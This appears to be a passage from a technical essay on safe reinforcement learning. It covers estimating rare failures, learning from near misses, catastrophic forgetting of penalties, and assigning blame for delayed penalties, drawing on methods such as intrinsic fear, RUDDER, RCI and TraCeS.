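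That work only evaluated a fixed policy. In *FIRE*, Siew, Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended the method to Q-learning, so that the agent could learn how to respond to failures, and proved that the algorithm converges to the best policy. Their agent decides where to run a mobile user's computing service and whether to store a backup on another server. Servers failed 1% of the time. Trained with importance sampling, the agent learned to place backups and had a lower average cost than agents trained with failures at their natural rate, though storing backups made its cost higher when nothing failed. This is only modest evidence about failures a hundred times rarer, because 1% is a fairly high failure rate.

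Later methods also search for the circumstances that cause failures. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, train an adversary to control the disturbances in the environment. In a small grid world where the adversary moved a patch of lava, the agent's failure rate was about 0.4%. The method needed 552 episodes on average to reach a stable estimate, compared with 19,306 for plain sampling. Its episodes were longer, so this 35-fold reduction in episodes was about a ninefold reduction in time steps.

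The gain can be larger for much rarer events. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a language model produces rare action sequences, some with probabilities as low as one in a billion. The method alters the model's weights to make the event more common, then corrects for the change. In the settings where the researchers could check it best, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling with the same computing effort for events rarer than one in ten million.

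The gain depends on choosing the right simulated distribution. Corso and colleagues show that the ideal one contains only failures, each in proportion to its true probability, but constructing it requires the failure rate being estimated. Algorithms therefore have to learn an approximation, which may concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another. Weights can also become very large in long episodes, because each weight is the product of the ratios at every step. A hundred steps with a ratio of 1.1 give a weight of almost 14,000. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) guards against this in its tests of language models by drawing some samples from the true distribution. If half the samples come from it, no weight can exceed 2.

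Importance sampling also needs control over whatever causes the failure, and nobody can make real gusts a thousand times more frequent. The designer needs to know the true probability of each disturbance to calculate the weights, but doesn't need a formula for the whole environment. If the shortcut causes a fall once in 10,000 tries but the designer believes the rate is once in 100,000, the weighted penalty is 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the shortcut appears to gain 0.04. Frank and colleagues assume that the rate is known, and expect that learning it from data would be difficult in practice.

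### Learning from near misses

A real robot may come close to falling much more often than it falls. Suppose it stumbles on 1 in 100 shortcuts, and 1 in 100 stumbles becomes a fall. In 10,000 shortcuts it will stumble about 100 times, enough to measure the stumbling rate to within 10%. But it will fall only about once, so it will know little about how often a stumble becomes a fall. Near misses can substitute for failures only if that rate is known from another source or the agent can learn it without many falls.

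In a simulator, the agent can learn how often a rare failure such as a fall occurs by restarting from the stumbles that precede it. If 10,000 ordinary runs produce 100 stumbles, and 10,000 restarts from those stumbles produce 100 falls, the estimated failure rate is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, with a relative error of about 14%. Plain sampling would need about 500,000 runs for the same accuracy. This method is called multilevel splitting, and *Safe Start* (2026) lists it with importance sampling as a standard remedy for rare events. It works here only if every fall begins with a stumble and the 100 recorded stumbles are typical.

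In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) measure how many safe actions remain in each state, rather than the probability of failure. A state with few safe actions is close to being irrecoverable, even if the robot has never failed there. Their algorithm assumes that this measure changes smoothly between similar states and actions, so it can infer the boundary of the safe region from the measure's decline.

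In a simulation of a running robot, this worked along most of the boundary with few or no failures. Along one edge the measure dropped abruptly, and the algorithm needed many more failures to find that edge. Overall, it failed in about 40 of 500 samples (8%). Heim and colleagues recommend the method for robots whose failures are costly but not critical.

In driving, the usual measure is distance or time to collision. *ScenePilot* (2026) trains a risk critic by TD learning from collisions and a distance-based signal, while another program creates dangerous encounters for it to learn from. The distance-based signal gives the critic information at almost every step, but it relies on closeness indicating danger. Two cars passing safely in opposite lanes may be closer together than two cars about to collide at a junction.

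*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that learning from crashes alone is statistically inefficient and proposes adding near misses for which a model estimates a high crash probability. This reduces the variance of the estimates without requiring more crashes. But if the model misjudges which near misses are dangerous, adding more of them won't correct the error.

### Learning from recorded failures

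An agent can also use its past failures to find situations where it is likely to fail again. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, train a small network on a robot's successes and failures to rank situations by risk. They collect more training data from risky situations and use importance weights to correct approximately for the oversampling. They train a second policy, the specialist, on this data. In most tests, the specialist takes over only when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and the original policy acts otherwise.

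On Go2, a simulated four-legged robot, the original policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000, or once in about 2,800 runs. The team compared their full method with a version whose specialist trained on randomly collected data:

| Failure rate | Original policy | Random data, with switching | Risk-guided data, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, walking (per 10,000) | 3.58 | 3.38 | 1.47 |
| ManiSkill, simulated arm (%) | 5.84 | 3.27 | 2.08 |
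| LIBERO, simulated arm (%) | 1.87 | 1.68 | 1.40 |
| RoboTwin, simulated arms (%) | 14.40 | 14.00 | 13.30 |
| Real arm moving a banana (%) | 11.15 | 8.53 | 3.72 |

Training on risk-guided data gave the lowest failure rate in every test, but some of the differences are uncertain. On LIBERO, the margin over random data is small enough to be due to chance. The real arm made only 50 test attempts, which carry about as much information after weighting as 12 unweighted attempts. On Go2, the guided method also had more rounds of training, and nearly half of its improvement came from lowering the threshold at which the specialist takes over.

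The method relies on future failures resembling recorded ones. Reweighting the data or replaying one recorded fall many times changes how often the agent trains on a situation, but can't supply situations that the agent never collected. In a simple classification test, He and colleagues trained one network on ten repeated examples from a single exceptional region and another on one example from each of ten regions. On the nine regions missing from the first network's training data, the first network's accuracy was 45% and the second's was 77%. However, the second network had less varied ordinary examples, and its accuracy on ordinary cases was 71%, compared with 92% for the first.

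## What happens when avoidance works and penalties stop arriving

An agent that learns to avoid a penalty also stops collecting evidence about it, so its estimate of the danger rests on old experience. An accurate estimate may fade, leading the agent to incur the penalty again, while an overestimate may persist because the agent never retries the action that would correct it.

### How a network loses a warning

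In a neural network, all the estimates depend on the same parameters, so learning about one state also shifts the estimates for others. Falls in the training data keep pulling down the estimates near the edge. Once the falls stop, those estimates can drift. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, where "catastrophic" refers to how completely the network can lose what it learned.

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) shows the effect with a game called Adventure Seeker. The player stands on a hill at a position s between 0 and 1, and starts each episode between 0.25 and 0.75. Each action moves the player 0.01 left or right, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step is s, so the player earns more higher up. The episode ends if the player goes past 1 and falls off the hill, or drops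 below 0. The best policy is to move right below a certain height and left above it.

Lipton and colleagues trained a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network and a replay buffer. It quickly learned a good policy and avoided falling. With more training, it switched to moving right from every position, and it kept falling periodically for as long as training continued. They attribute this to the shape of the reward, which rises all the way to the edge. Without recent falls in the data to correct it, the network can extend that trend too far.

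A larger penalty doesn't solve this, because it has no effect on training once the falls have left the replay buffer. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) reports the same problem in a Pong agent that never stopped failing, although its penalty was larger than any score it could earn.

An agent that stops falling trains on its past falls less and less often, even if its replay buffer keeps every step. Suppose 1,000 of the agent's first 100,000 steps end in a fall and no later step does. After 10 million steps, falls make up one step in 10,000. If the agent trains on random batches of 32 steps, only about one batch in 300 contains a fall.

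### Adding a penalty for being close to past failures

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, intrinsic fear, trains a second network to predict whether a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the algorithm puts the states within that radius into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer. The fear model trains on equal numbers from each, so old failures stay in its training data however rare new ones become. The DQN then learns from an altered target:

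r + max Q(s′,a′) − λF(s′).

Here F(s′) is the fear model's output, from 0 to 1, and λ is a weight called the fear factor. The algorithm raises λ gradually from zero to a fixed value, which made training more stable. If s′ is itself a catastrophe, the target is r − λ. The method needs someone who can recognise a catastrophe after it happens, but they don't have to list the states that lead to it.

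In Adventure Seeker, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 40, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs of the game. In Cart-Pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, a plain DQN settled into a constant rate of failure. With intrinsic fear and a radius of 5, some agents survived for millions of steps, while others failed many times. In the unsuccessful runs, the fear model gave a warning only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. A radius of 20 worked much better.

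The radius therefore has to be longer than the time to failure, or the danger buffer will hold only states the agent can't recover from. But a longer radius labels more harmless states as dangerous, which could reduce the agent's reward.

Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on that cost. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy is in the danger zone with probability at most ε. The best policy under intrinsic fear then earns on average at most λε less per step than the original best policy. With λ = 40 and ε = 0.1%, the loss is at most 0.04. With ε = 2.5%, the limit is 1, the whole range of possible rewards, so it guarantees nothing. A second theorem allows for errors in the fear model and shows that the loss they cause shrinks as the model is trained on more examples.

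Training on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states also makes the fear model overestimate risk. Suppose 1% of all recorded states are in the danger buffer, and one state leads to a catastrophe within the radius on 10% of visits. If the model sampled the two buffers in their natural proportions, it would learn a risk of 10% for that state. With equal numbers from each, it learns about 92%. Equal sampling guards against forgetting but makes the agent more likely to avoid things unnecessarily.

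The team also tested the method on three Atari games, counting each lost life as a catastrophe, with a radius of 5 and a fear factor of 0.5. In Asteroids, it earned more reward than a DQN and had fewer catastrophes. In Seaquest, it earned much more reward than the DQN but lost lives at a similar rate. Lipton and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to trade lives for points. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the DQN never scored in the time allowed, while the agent with intrinsic fear learned to cross. The DQN never learned this game, so the other agent's advantage can't have come from forgetting less. The extra penalty probably helped by giving the agent something to learn from before it scored its first point.

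Lipton and colleagues tried a simpler remedy on the toy problems, showing the DQN its recorded catastrophes more often, but found no improvement over the plain DQN. They concluded that the agent needs a warning that begins some distance before the failure.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still store failures separately. Ju and colleagues train a safety critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright. They keep safe and unsafe examples in two buffers and draw a fixed proportion of each batch from each buffer. They give the same reason as Lipton and colleagues: falls become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained on recent experience may forget earlier kinds of failure.

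In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) measured how long a replay buffer delays forgetting. They trained simulated cars for 500,000 steps on each of four successive parking tasks that differed only in the angle of the parking spaces. PPO, which discards its data after each update, lost the first skill as soon as the second task began. Drama, which trains its policy inside a learned model of the environment, did too. Soft actor-critic, with a buffer of one million steps, kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million, when data from the first task had shrunk to a quarter of the buffer.

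When the team mixed the four tasks, each method did about as well as when it learned them separately, so the networks were large enough to hold all four skills. The team also tried elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks. By the end of training, PPO's success on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 90 percentage points without EWC and 76 with the best EWC settings.

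Those cars were forgetting how to park, not which actions to avoid. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, come closer to the question of penalties. Their simulated cheetah had to run without breaking a speed limit, while the researchers removed or restored one of its legs every million steps. They measured forgetting as the reward lost between leaving a task and returning to it, relative to the reward gained by learning it:

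| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 24% | 7,368 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 59% | 496 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,554 | 28% | 831 |
| PPO with replay of old data | 505 | 17% | 667 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 18% | 393 |

Safe EWC, the team's own method, combines EWC with a penalty of 5 per unit of cost. It had the lowest average cost, but its results varied so much between runs that its advantage over CPO is uncertain. Replay reduced forgetting but lost most of the reward. A variant of EWC that protected mainly the parameters behind low-cost behaviour, without penalising cost, broke the speed limit almost as often as plain PPO.

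All the methods broke the limit more often just after each change, although the limit stayed the same. Forgetting may not be the cause, because the same leg movements can produce a different speed after the robot loses a leg. On a four-legged ant robot, most methods forgot very little, partly because they were still improving when training ended. CPO was the exception, with 30% forgetting.

A cost critic can also underestimate danger without forgetting anything. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared critics' estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics in CPO and a Lagrangian method consistently underestimated it. When a policy exceeds its budget, training favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as Q-learning favours actions whose value it overestimates.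 Their method, MICE, adds a cost to states that resemble recently recorded unsafe ones. On four robots with speed limits, it stayed within the budget throughout training. But its memory holds unsafe states collected by the previous version of the policy, so it offers little protection against forgetting a danger encountered long ago.

Some forgetting may be unavoidable with present training methods. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines forgetting as a change, on average, in a learner's predictions when it trains on data simulated from those predictions. Such data contain no new information, so the predictions should stay the same on average. The neural networks tested, including a DQN playing Cart-Pole, forgot by this definition, although exact Bayesian learners do not. Forgetting occurred even when the data came from an unchanging source. In a regression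 task, the networks that learned most efficiently forgot a moderate amount.

These studies show that current methods still forget when the training data change. The evidence that penalised agents return to a danger when the task stays the same is older and comes mainly from Lipton and colleagues and from Saunders and colleagues. Replay also has to preserve the right experience. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that replaying past successes reduced lasting losses in seven of eight settings with language models, but those successes include no examples of penalised behaviour.

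### Avoiding an option that is worth taking

An agent can also make the opposite error, avoiding a good option, through bad luck alone. Suppose an option gives a normally distributed reward with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 10, and the alternative is worth 0. An agent that tries the option once and gives up after a loss will abandon it 46% of the time and never learn that it was worth taking.

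Continuing after a good start doesn't help much, because an agent that abandons an option as soon as its average result drops below zero will eventually do so about 87% of the time. The agent does better if it waits before judging. The chance of a negative average is 16% after 100 tries and about 2% after 400. But 400 tries would be too expensive if each bad result meant a broken robot.

An agent that overestimates an option's value keeps trying it and corrects the error, but an agent that underestimates it stops trying, so the error remains. Jerker Denrell and James March described this asymmetry in 2001 as the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too.

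This can happen even if the agent doesn't give up completely. Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) that estimates are too low on average whenever a poor first impression leads to fewer further tries. Suppose the agent tries the option above twice, then ten more times if the average is positive and only once more otherwise. By Denrell's formula, its expected final average is about −0.4, although the option is worth +1.

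This is because later tries correct an early overestimate more than an early underestimate. If the first two results average 10 too high, ten more tries reduce the expected error to 1.7. If they average 10 too low, one more try only reduces it to 6.7.

Denrell proves the same result for a learner that gives more weight to recent outcomes, as one with a fixed learning rate does. Bayesian learners take the number of tries into account, and their estimates are right on average across learners. But with normally distributed rewards and prior beliefs, more than half of them end up with an estimate below the prior average. If the learner keeps trying, the bias eventually disappears.

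### Tables and networks

If an agent stores action values in a table, an entry changes only when the agent updates that action in that state. If a robot stops rolling off the stairs, the value of −100 for rolling off stays in the table indefinitely. The effect of a rare penalty can fade from the table only while the robot keeps taking the risky action. Lipton and colleagues therefore treat forgetting as a problem of function approximation.

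For the same reason, a mistaken value can stay in the table. If one unlucky slip gives a harmless doormat a value of −10, a greedy robot will never step on it again, so the entry will never change. Random exploration would eventually correct the value, but it would also make the robot retest the stairs. In Ameloot's A-learning, even exploration can't correct the mistake, because danger flags are permanent. The robot will go on avoiding the stairs even if the owner puts a gate across them.

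Networks can make both errors at once. A robot that has fallen down the stairs may also avoid a patterned rug that resembles them, and later training on other rooms may shift its value estimates for both. If both estimates rise, the robot tries the rug again, which is useful, but it may also return to the stairs and fall.

Animals show a related kind of persistence. In a typical experiment, a light warns a rat that a shock is coming, and the rat can avoid the shock by jumping a barrier. *Safety out of control*, a review of dopamine and defensive behaviour, describes why this puzzled early learning theorists. Shocks are absent nearly all the time, so it was unclear how their absence could reinforce anything. According to two-factor theory, the animal first learns to fear the light, and then learns to jump because jumping ends the fear. Temporal-difference models give a similar account. Suppose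 the critic has learned a value of −10 for the light, the far side of the barrier is worth 0, and γ is 1. A jump then produces a TD error of 0 + 0 − (−10) = +10, which strengthens jumping although the rat received no reward. Each jump also raises the light's value towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value is about −1.2 after 20 jumps, so the reinforcement fades, but the actor's preference for jumping remains. If jumping takes a little effort, that preference can slowly wear away. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment that fits this pattern. The experimenters switched off the shocks when they first let the rodents jump. The rodents jumped sooner and sooner over the first 20 trials and kept avoiding for many more. After 270 trials, they were staying put for longer than the shock had once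 taken to arrive.

Artificial agents can be too cautious to discover a safe route. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a maze with a short, risky path and a longer path whose fixed cost is within the limit. A risk-averse agent took neither because it overestimated the cost of the long path. An agent that explored optimistically learned to take the long path. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act from images, two versions of PPO that account for costs earned almost no reward on most tasks when violations had severe consequences. On one task, however, PPO-Lagrangian learned to climb down to the bottom of a cave without falling.

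Optimism makes an agent test actions it has little evidence about, but some of those tests may end in real failures. A designer who can train in simulation can allow many retests, but with a real robot it may be better to leave a few harmless rugs uncleaned.

### Safety critics that have seen only cautious behaviour

A safety critic may also lack evidence because a cautious policy collected its training data. This matters when the critic screens the actions of a less cautious policy. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, using a robot arm that had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them.

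In the usual method, a safety policy and its critic learn together from the safety policy's data. That policy only has to avoid a spill, so it may never grasp the bag. The critic then learns how safe the cautious actions are but gets few examples of dragging or lifting, the actions it must judge when the arm is at work. It has to extrapolate to those actions, so its estimates may be wrong. The filter lets a spill happen if they are too high and blocks a safe lift if they are too low.

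To fix this, Nakamura and colleagues take half the critic's training runs from the safety policy and half from the policy that does the task. They tested the mix by having the arm make an unsafe diagonal lift while a filter corrected its movements. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's data, the arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. With mixed data, it slid the bag along the table and spilled the sweets less often.

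A further test of 60 trials used a policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Without a filter, the policy lifted the bag safely in 38% of trials and spilled the sweets in the rest. A filter that switched to the safety policy whenever it detected danger prevented every spill, but the arm still lifted the bag in only 38% of trials. The complete method's new filter, which looks for a safe action close to the intended one, raised the success rate to 80%, also without a spill.

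Mixed data alone can't explain that rise, because the new filter's estimate of how close the arm is to failure was also trained to change smoothly. Without that smoothing, success stayed at 38%. The evidence for mixing the data comes from the smaller test with the diagonal lift.

The remedy also requires a task policy that exists before the critic is trained and stays fixed during that training. If the task policy later learns new movements, the critic will again have to evaluate actions that are missing from its data. Trying those movements in a learned model, as Nakamura and colleagues did, avoids real spills during training, but the model needs recorded examples of spills.

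## Delayed penalties and finding the action to blame

An agent can record many failures without being able to identify which of its actions caused them. A vacuum's brush might jam an hour after it swallows a ribbon, by which time, at one step per second, the vacuum has taken another 3,600 steps. Or its owner might mark the evening's cleaning "bad" because of a scratch on the floor. The scratch happened at one particular step, but the vacuum receives the penalty only later.

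When a penalty is a delayed consequence of an action, the states in between usually connect the two, and value estimates can propagate back through them. For example, a robot that can sense its brush slowing down passes through such states while the ribbon winds round the brush. When the penalty is a label given later, there may be no connecting states. At the end of the evening, the robot may be in the same state whether or not it scratched the floor, so no estimate based on that state alone can predict the label. The single score that a language model gets for a whole response is a label of this kind.

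With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives 1,000 steps after an action adds only about 0.004 to the penalty counted against that action. If the harm itself comes 1,000 steps later, the designer has at least chosen to give it little weight, but if the harm was immediate and only the label came late, the discount is a mistake.

### Accumulated errors and noisy returns

One-step updates pass a penalty back slowly, as the ramp example showed, and they also pass back any error in the next state's estimate. If every update adds an error of 0.1 in the same direction and γ is 1, the estimate 512 steps before the end of an episode is off by about 51. With γ = 0.99, the accumulated error levels off at 10. But a penalty of 100 at the end of the episode then changes the estimate 512 steps earlier by only about 0.6, so the error can hide it.

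Using the whole return as the target avoids these errors but includes the rewards from everything else that happened during the episode. Suppose the jam has a penalty of 10 and the reward at each of the 3,600 steps varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.5. The hour's total then has a standard deviation of 30. The robot needs about 70 runs with a ribbon and 70 without for the jam's effect to be twice its standard error. Doubling the delay doubles the number of runs needed.

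Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove in *RUDDER* that both problems can grow exponentially with the delay. One-step learning needs exponentially many updates to correct an error. If the agent learns from whole returns instead, a single delayed reward can make the estimates for exponentially many states noisier.

An n-step return is a compromise. The agent adds up the rewards for n steps and uses an estimate only for what follows:

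r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ).

With n = 64, the errors in the first example build up over 8 updates instead of 512 and total 0.8 instead of 51. The noise comes from only 64 steps. However, the rewards in that window depend on what the agent did next. If it made a harmless turn and then drove off a ledge ten steps later while exploring, the turn gets a low estimate too.

### Does more data solve the problem?

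Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, tested whether enough data makes up for a long horizon. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts during training.

Park and colleagues' simplest task resembles a combination lock. The states form a row, and the agent has two possible actions in each. The correct action moves it forward one state and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. They trained one deep Q-network with one-step updates and another with 64-step updates on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. The training recordings covered each lock's states and actions evenly.

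The success of the one-step version fell faster as the locks got longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, so their estimates fitted their own targets about equally well. But the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end. A designer who checks only the TD error could miss that the estimates for distant penalties are badly wrong. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

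The team then recorded up to a billion steps for each of four simulated robot tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks. The table compares the success rates of one of these methods, a version of soft actor-critic that stays close to the recorded actions, with two alternatives. The first is the same method with updates of 25 or 50 steps. The second, SHARSA, also splits the policy into one part that picks a subgoal 25 or 50 steps ahead and another that imitates the recorded actions that lead to such subgoals.

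| Task | One-step updates | 25- or 50-step updates | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 16% | 71% | 96% |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 16% | 36% | 71% |
| Moving eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| Humanoid in a maze | 36% | 91% | 53% |

The maze figures are for 100 million recorded steps and the others are for a billion. The difference between the first two columns is the best evidence about the horizon, because those versions had the same network sizes and differed mainly in the length of their updates. Making the one-step network up to 35 times larger did not generally close the gap.

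With only a million steps of data on the 20-button puzzle, the one-step version succeeded 17% of the time and the versions with longer updates never succeeded. This matters when penalties are rare and data about failure is scarce. The tasks rewarded reaching goals and had no harm to avoid. Cost critics use the same kind of update, so I expect the same errors to build up in them, but this experiment didn't measure that.

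Shortening the horizon can also exclude the penalty. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning from fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data. If a robot learned only from separate 50-step segments, and the penalty for swallowing a ribbon came after the segment ended, swallowing the ribbon would look as good as driving round it. An n-step return avoids this only if the value estimate added at the end accounts for the later penalty.

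### Sharing a penalty among earlier steps

RUDDER introduced return decomposition, which replaces passing value estimates back one step at a time with a prediction problem. A sequence model reads an episode from the beginning and predicts its total return after every step. The change in the prediction at each step becomes the reward for that step. Arjona-Medina and colleagues used an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries a memory from one step to the next, as the sequence model.

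Suppose the total penalty is 1 if the episode ends in a violation and 0 if it doesn't. Over four steps, the model's predicted chance of a violation rises to 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9, and a violation follows. Starting from zero, the increases are 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.9, so the last step also gets the missing 0.1. The four steps therefore get penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, with half the blame going to the third step, where the prediction rose most.

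If the same episode had ended safely, the first three costs would be unchanged and the last would be 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, for a total of 0. The third step gets a cost of 0.5 either way, so the agent can learn from a narrow escape as well as from an accident.

This also removes most of the delay. After the third step, the remaining penalty is 0.3 if a violation follows and −0.7 if it doesn't. If the prediction of 0.7 is right, the average is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate penalty, without estimating anything about the future. Each episode's total is the same as before, so every policy keeps its expected return when γ is 1, and the best policies stay the same even if the predictions are poor.

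In one of RUDDER's original tests, an agent on a grid could defuse a time bomb. Defusing it brought a reward with a probability of one half, and only at the end of the episode, while every move towards the bomb brought a small immediate penalty. RUDDER learned the task faster than whole-return methods and methods with eligibility traces at every delay tested, and its advantage grew roughly exponentially with the delay.

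The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO made learning faster on 32 games and slower on 20, and gave higher final scores on 29 and lower ones on 23. A split of 29 to 23 could easily be chance. The improvement was largest in games with long delays, such as Bowling, where RUDDER assigned reward to the actions that steered the ball.

Redistribution can go wrong in two ways. The model may predict the outcome from a late symptom and ignore the action that caused it. If the brush's motor strains just before every jam, the model can predict the jam from the strain alone and assign no blame to the ribbon. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this explaining away, and try to prevent it by giving the model the changes between successive states. The predictions may also fluctuate for no good reason, and every fluctuation becomes a reward or a penalty. An LSTM is less prone to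 this than a network that makes a fresh prediction from each state, but it has trouble with very long episodes.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several later methods that simplified the calculation. One learns a reward for each step so that the rewards add up to the episode's total. Another divides the total equally, which in the example gives each of the four steps a penalty of 0.25. Equal shares can work if the agent has enough varied episodes, because a harmless step will also occur in many episodes that end well.

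### Inferring costs from stop signals

*Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) applies RUDDER's idea to safety. Its method, RCI, starts from recordings in which a supervisor or a monitor stopped the robot at its first violation. The stop shows when the violation happened but not which earlier actions led to it. Without additional labels, RCI trains an LSTM to predict the violation, turns the changes in its predictions into a cost for each step, and trains a policy on these costs with a Lagrange multiplier.

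The team tested RCI on a simulated car in highway traffic and a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a spherical hazard. For each task they recorded 5,000 episodes from policies that ignored safety, and cut each episode off at its first violation. The comparison included three other methods with the same learning algorithm:

- Reward-Only ignored the stops.
- Sparse gave a cost of 1 to the last step and 0 to all the others.
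- Hazard used a classifier trained to recognise steps from unsafe episodes and, separately, the steps at which they ended.

RCI had far fewer violations than Sparse or Hazard, and Gelo and colleagues report a roughly fivefold reduction overall. On the highway they found no statistically significant loss of return compared with Reward-Only (p = 0.35), but they had so few training runs that they could have missed a moderate loss. They also trained each method with several budgets and reported the policy with the fewest violations. An owner who has only recordings would have to try out the candidate policies to choose one this way.

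With Sparse, the cost critic's estimate stayed close to zero until the car was almost at the point of violation, whereas with RCI it rose gradually as the car approached traffic. A tight budget could still make the RCI car drive so cautiously that it left the highway.

To test the effect of bad labels, the team moved the recorded stops by up to 15 steps in either direction and, in a separate test, reversed the labels of 20% of the episodes. Violations rose more sharply with Sparse and Hazard than with RCI. RCI's advantage also held whether the recordings came from trained drivers, random actions or a mixture. RCI still needs recordings with enough safe driving to learn from, and so far it handles only one kind of violation at a time.

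### The equivalence theorem and discounting

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the constrained problem unchanged. The redistributed costs in each episode add up to the original cost, so every policy has the same expected cost, the same policies stay within the budget, and the best policy is the same. This holds however inaccurate the LSTM is, because the cost at the last step makes up any difference. A model that always predicted 0 would satisfy the theorem and reproduce Sparse exactly, so the evidence that redistribution finds the right steps has to come from the experiments.

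The proof adds up costs without discounting. But the paper defines the budget using a discount factor below 1, and the learning algorithm discounts as well. In the four-step example with γ = 0.9, the original cost of 1 on the last step counts as 0.9³ = 0.73. The redistributed costs count as

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 + 0.73 × 0.3 = 0.81.

The two totals no longer match, because redistribution moves the penalty to earlier steps, where it is discounted less. If the episode ends safely, the original total is 0 but the redistributed total is about 0.08, so a narrow escape still incurs a penalty.

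Such differences can change which policy looks safer. Suppose policy A takes a 10% risk on its first step, with any failure coming 100 steps later. Policy B takes a 12% risk at that later step, and any failure is immediate. Assume that the model's prediction rises only when the robot takes the risk. With γ = 0.99, the original costs are 0.037 for A and 0.044 for B, so A correctly looks safer. After redistribution, A's cost is 0.1 and B's is still 0.044. A budget of 0.05 would then allow B and rule out A, even though A fails less often.

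When episodes have a fixed length, a designer can restore the theorem by setting γ to 1 for costs. Otherwise, the designer has to treat the equivalence as approximate. The mismatch has one benefit, which is that A's redistributed cost equals its true failure rate of 10%, while ordinary discounting cuts it to 3.7%. However, two risks taken at different times no longer count equally.

### Learning from labels on whole runs

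*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) assumes even less information. The agent doesn't know what counts as a cost or how much of it is acceptable. A driver who leaves the lane briefly to avoid a pothole may be fine, while the same move at high speed on a clear road is not. The agent learns only whether a run, or its first part, stayed within bounds. If a run is acceptable up to step 20 and unacceptable by step 40, the violation happened in between.

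TraCeS estimates the probability that no violation has happened so far as a product with one factor for each step:

P(no violation by step t) = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_t.

Each factor lies between 0 and 1, so the probability of no violation never rises. The cost of a step with factor f is −ln f, which is 0 if the step leaves the probability unchanged. In the four-step example, the probability falls to 0.9, then 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The third factor is 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the fourth is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.333.

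| Step | Chance of violation | Cost with RCI | Cost with TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.10 |

TraCeS assigns the highest cost to the fourth step, because that step removes two-thirds of the remaining chance of being safe, a slightly larger share than the third step removes. The same numbers also have different meanings in the two methods, because RCI predicts whether the episode will end in a violation, while TraCeS estimates whether one has already happened. For the robot on the ramp, an ideal RCI model would assign the cost to the turn onto the ramp. An ideal TraCeS model would assign it to the fall, and the cost critic would still have to propagate it back to the turn.

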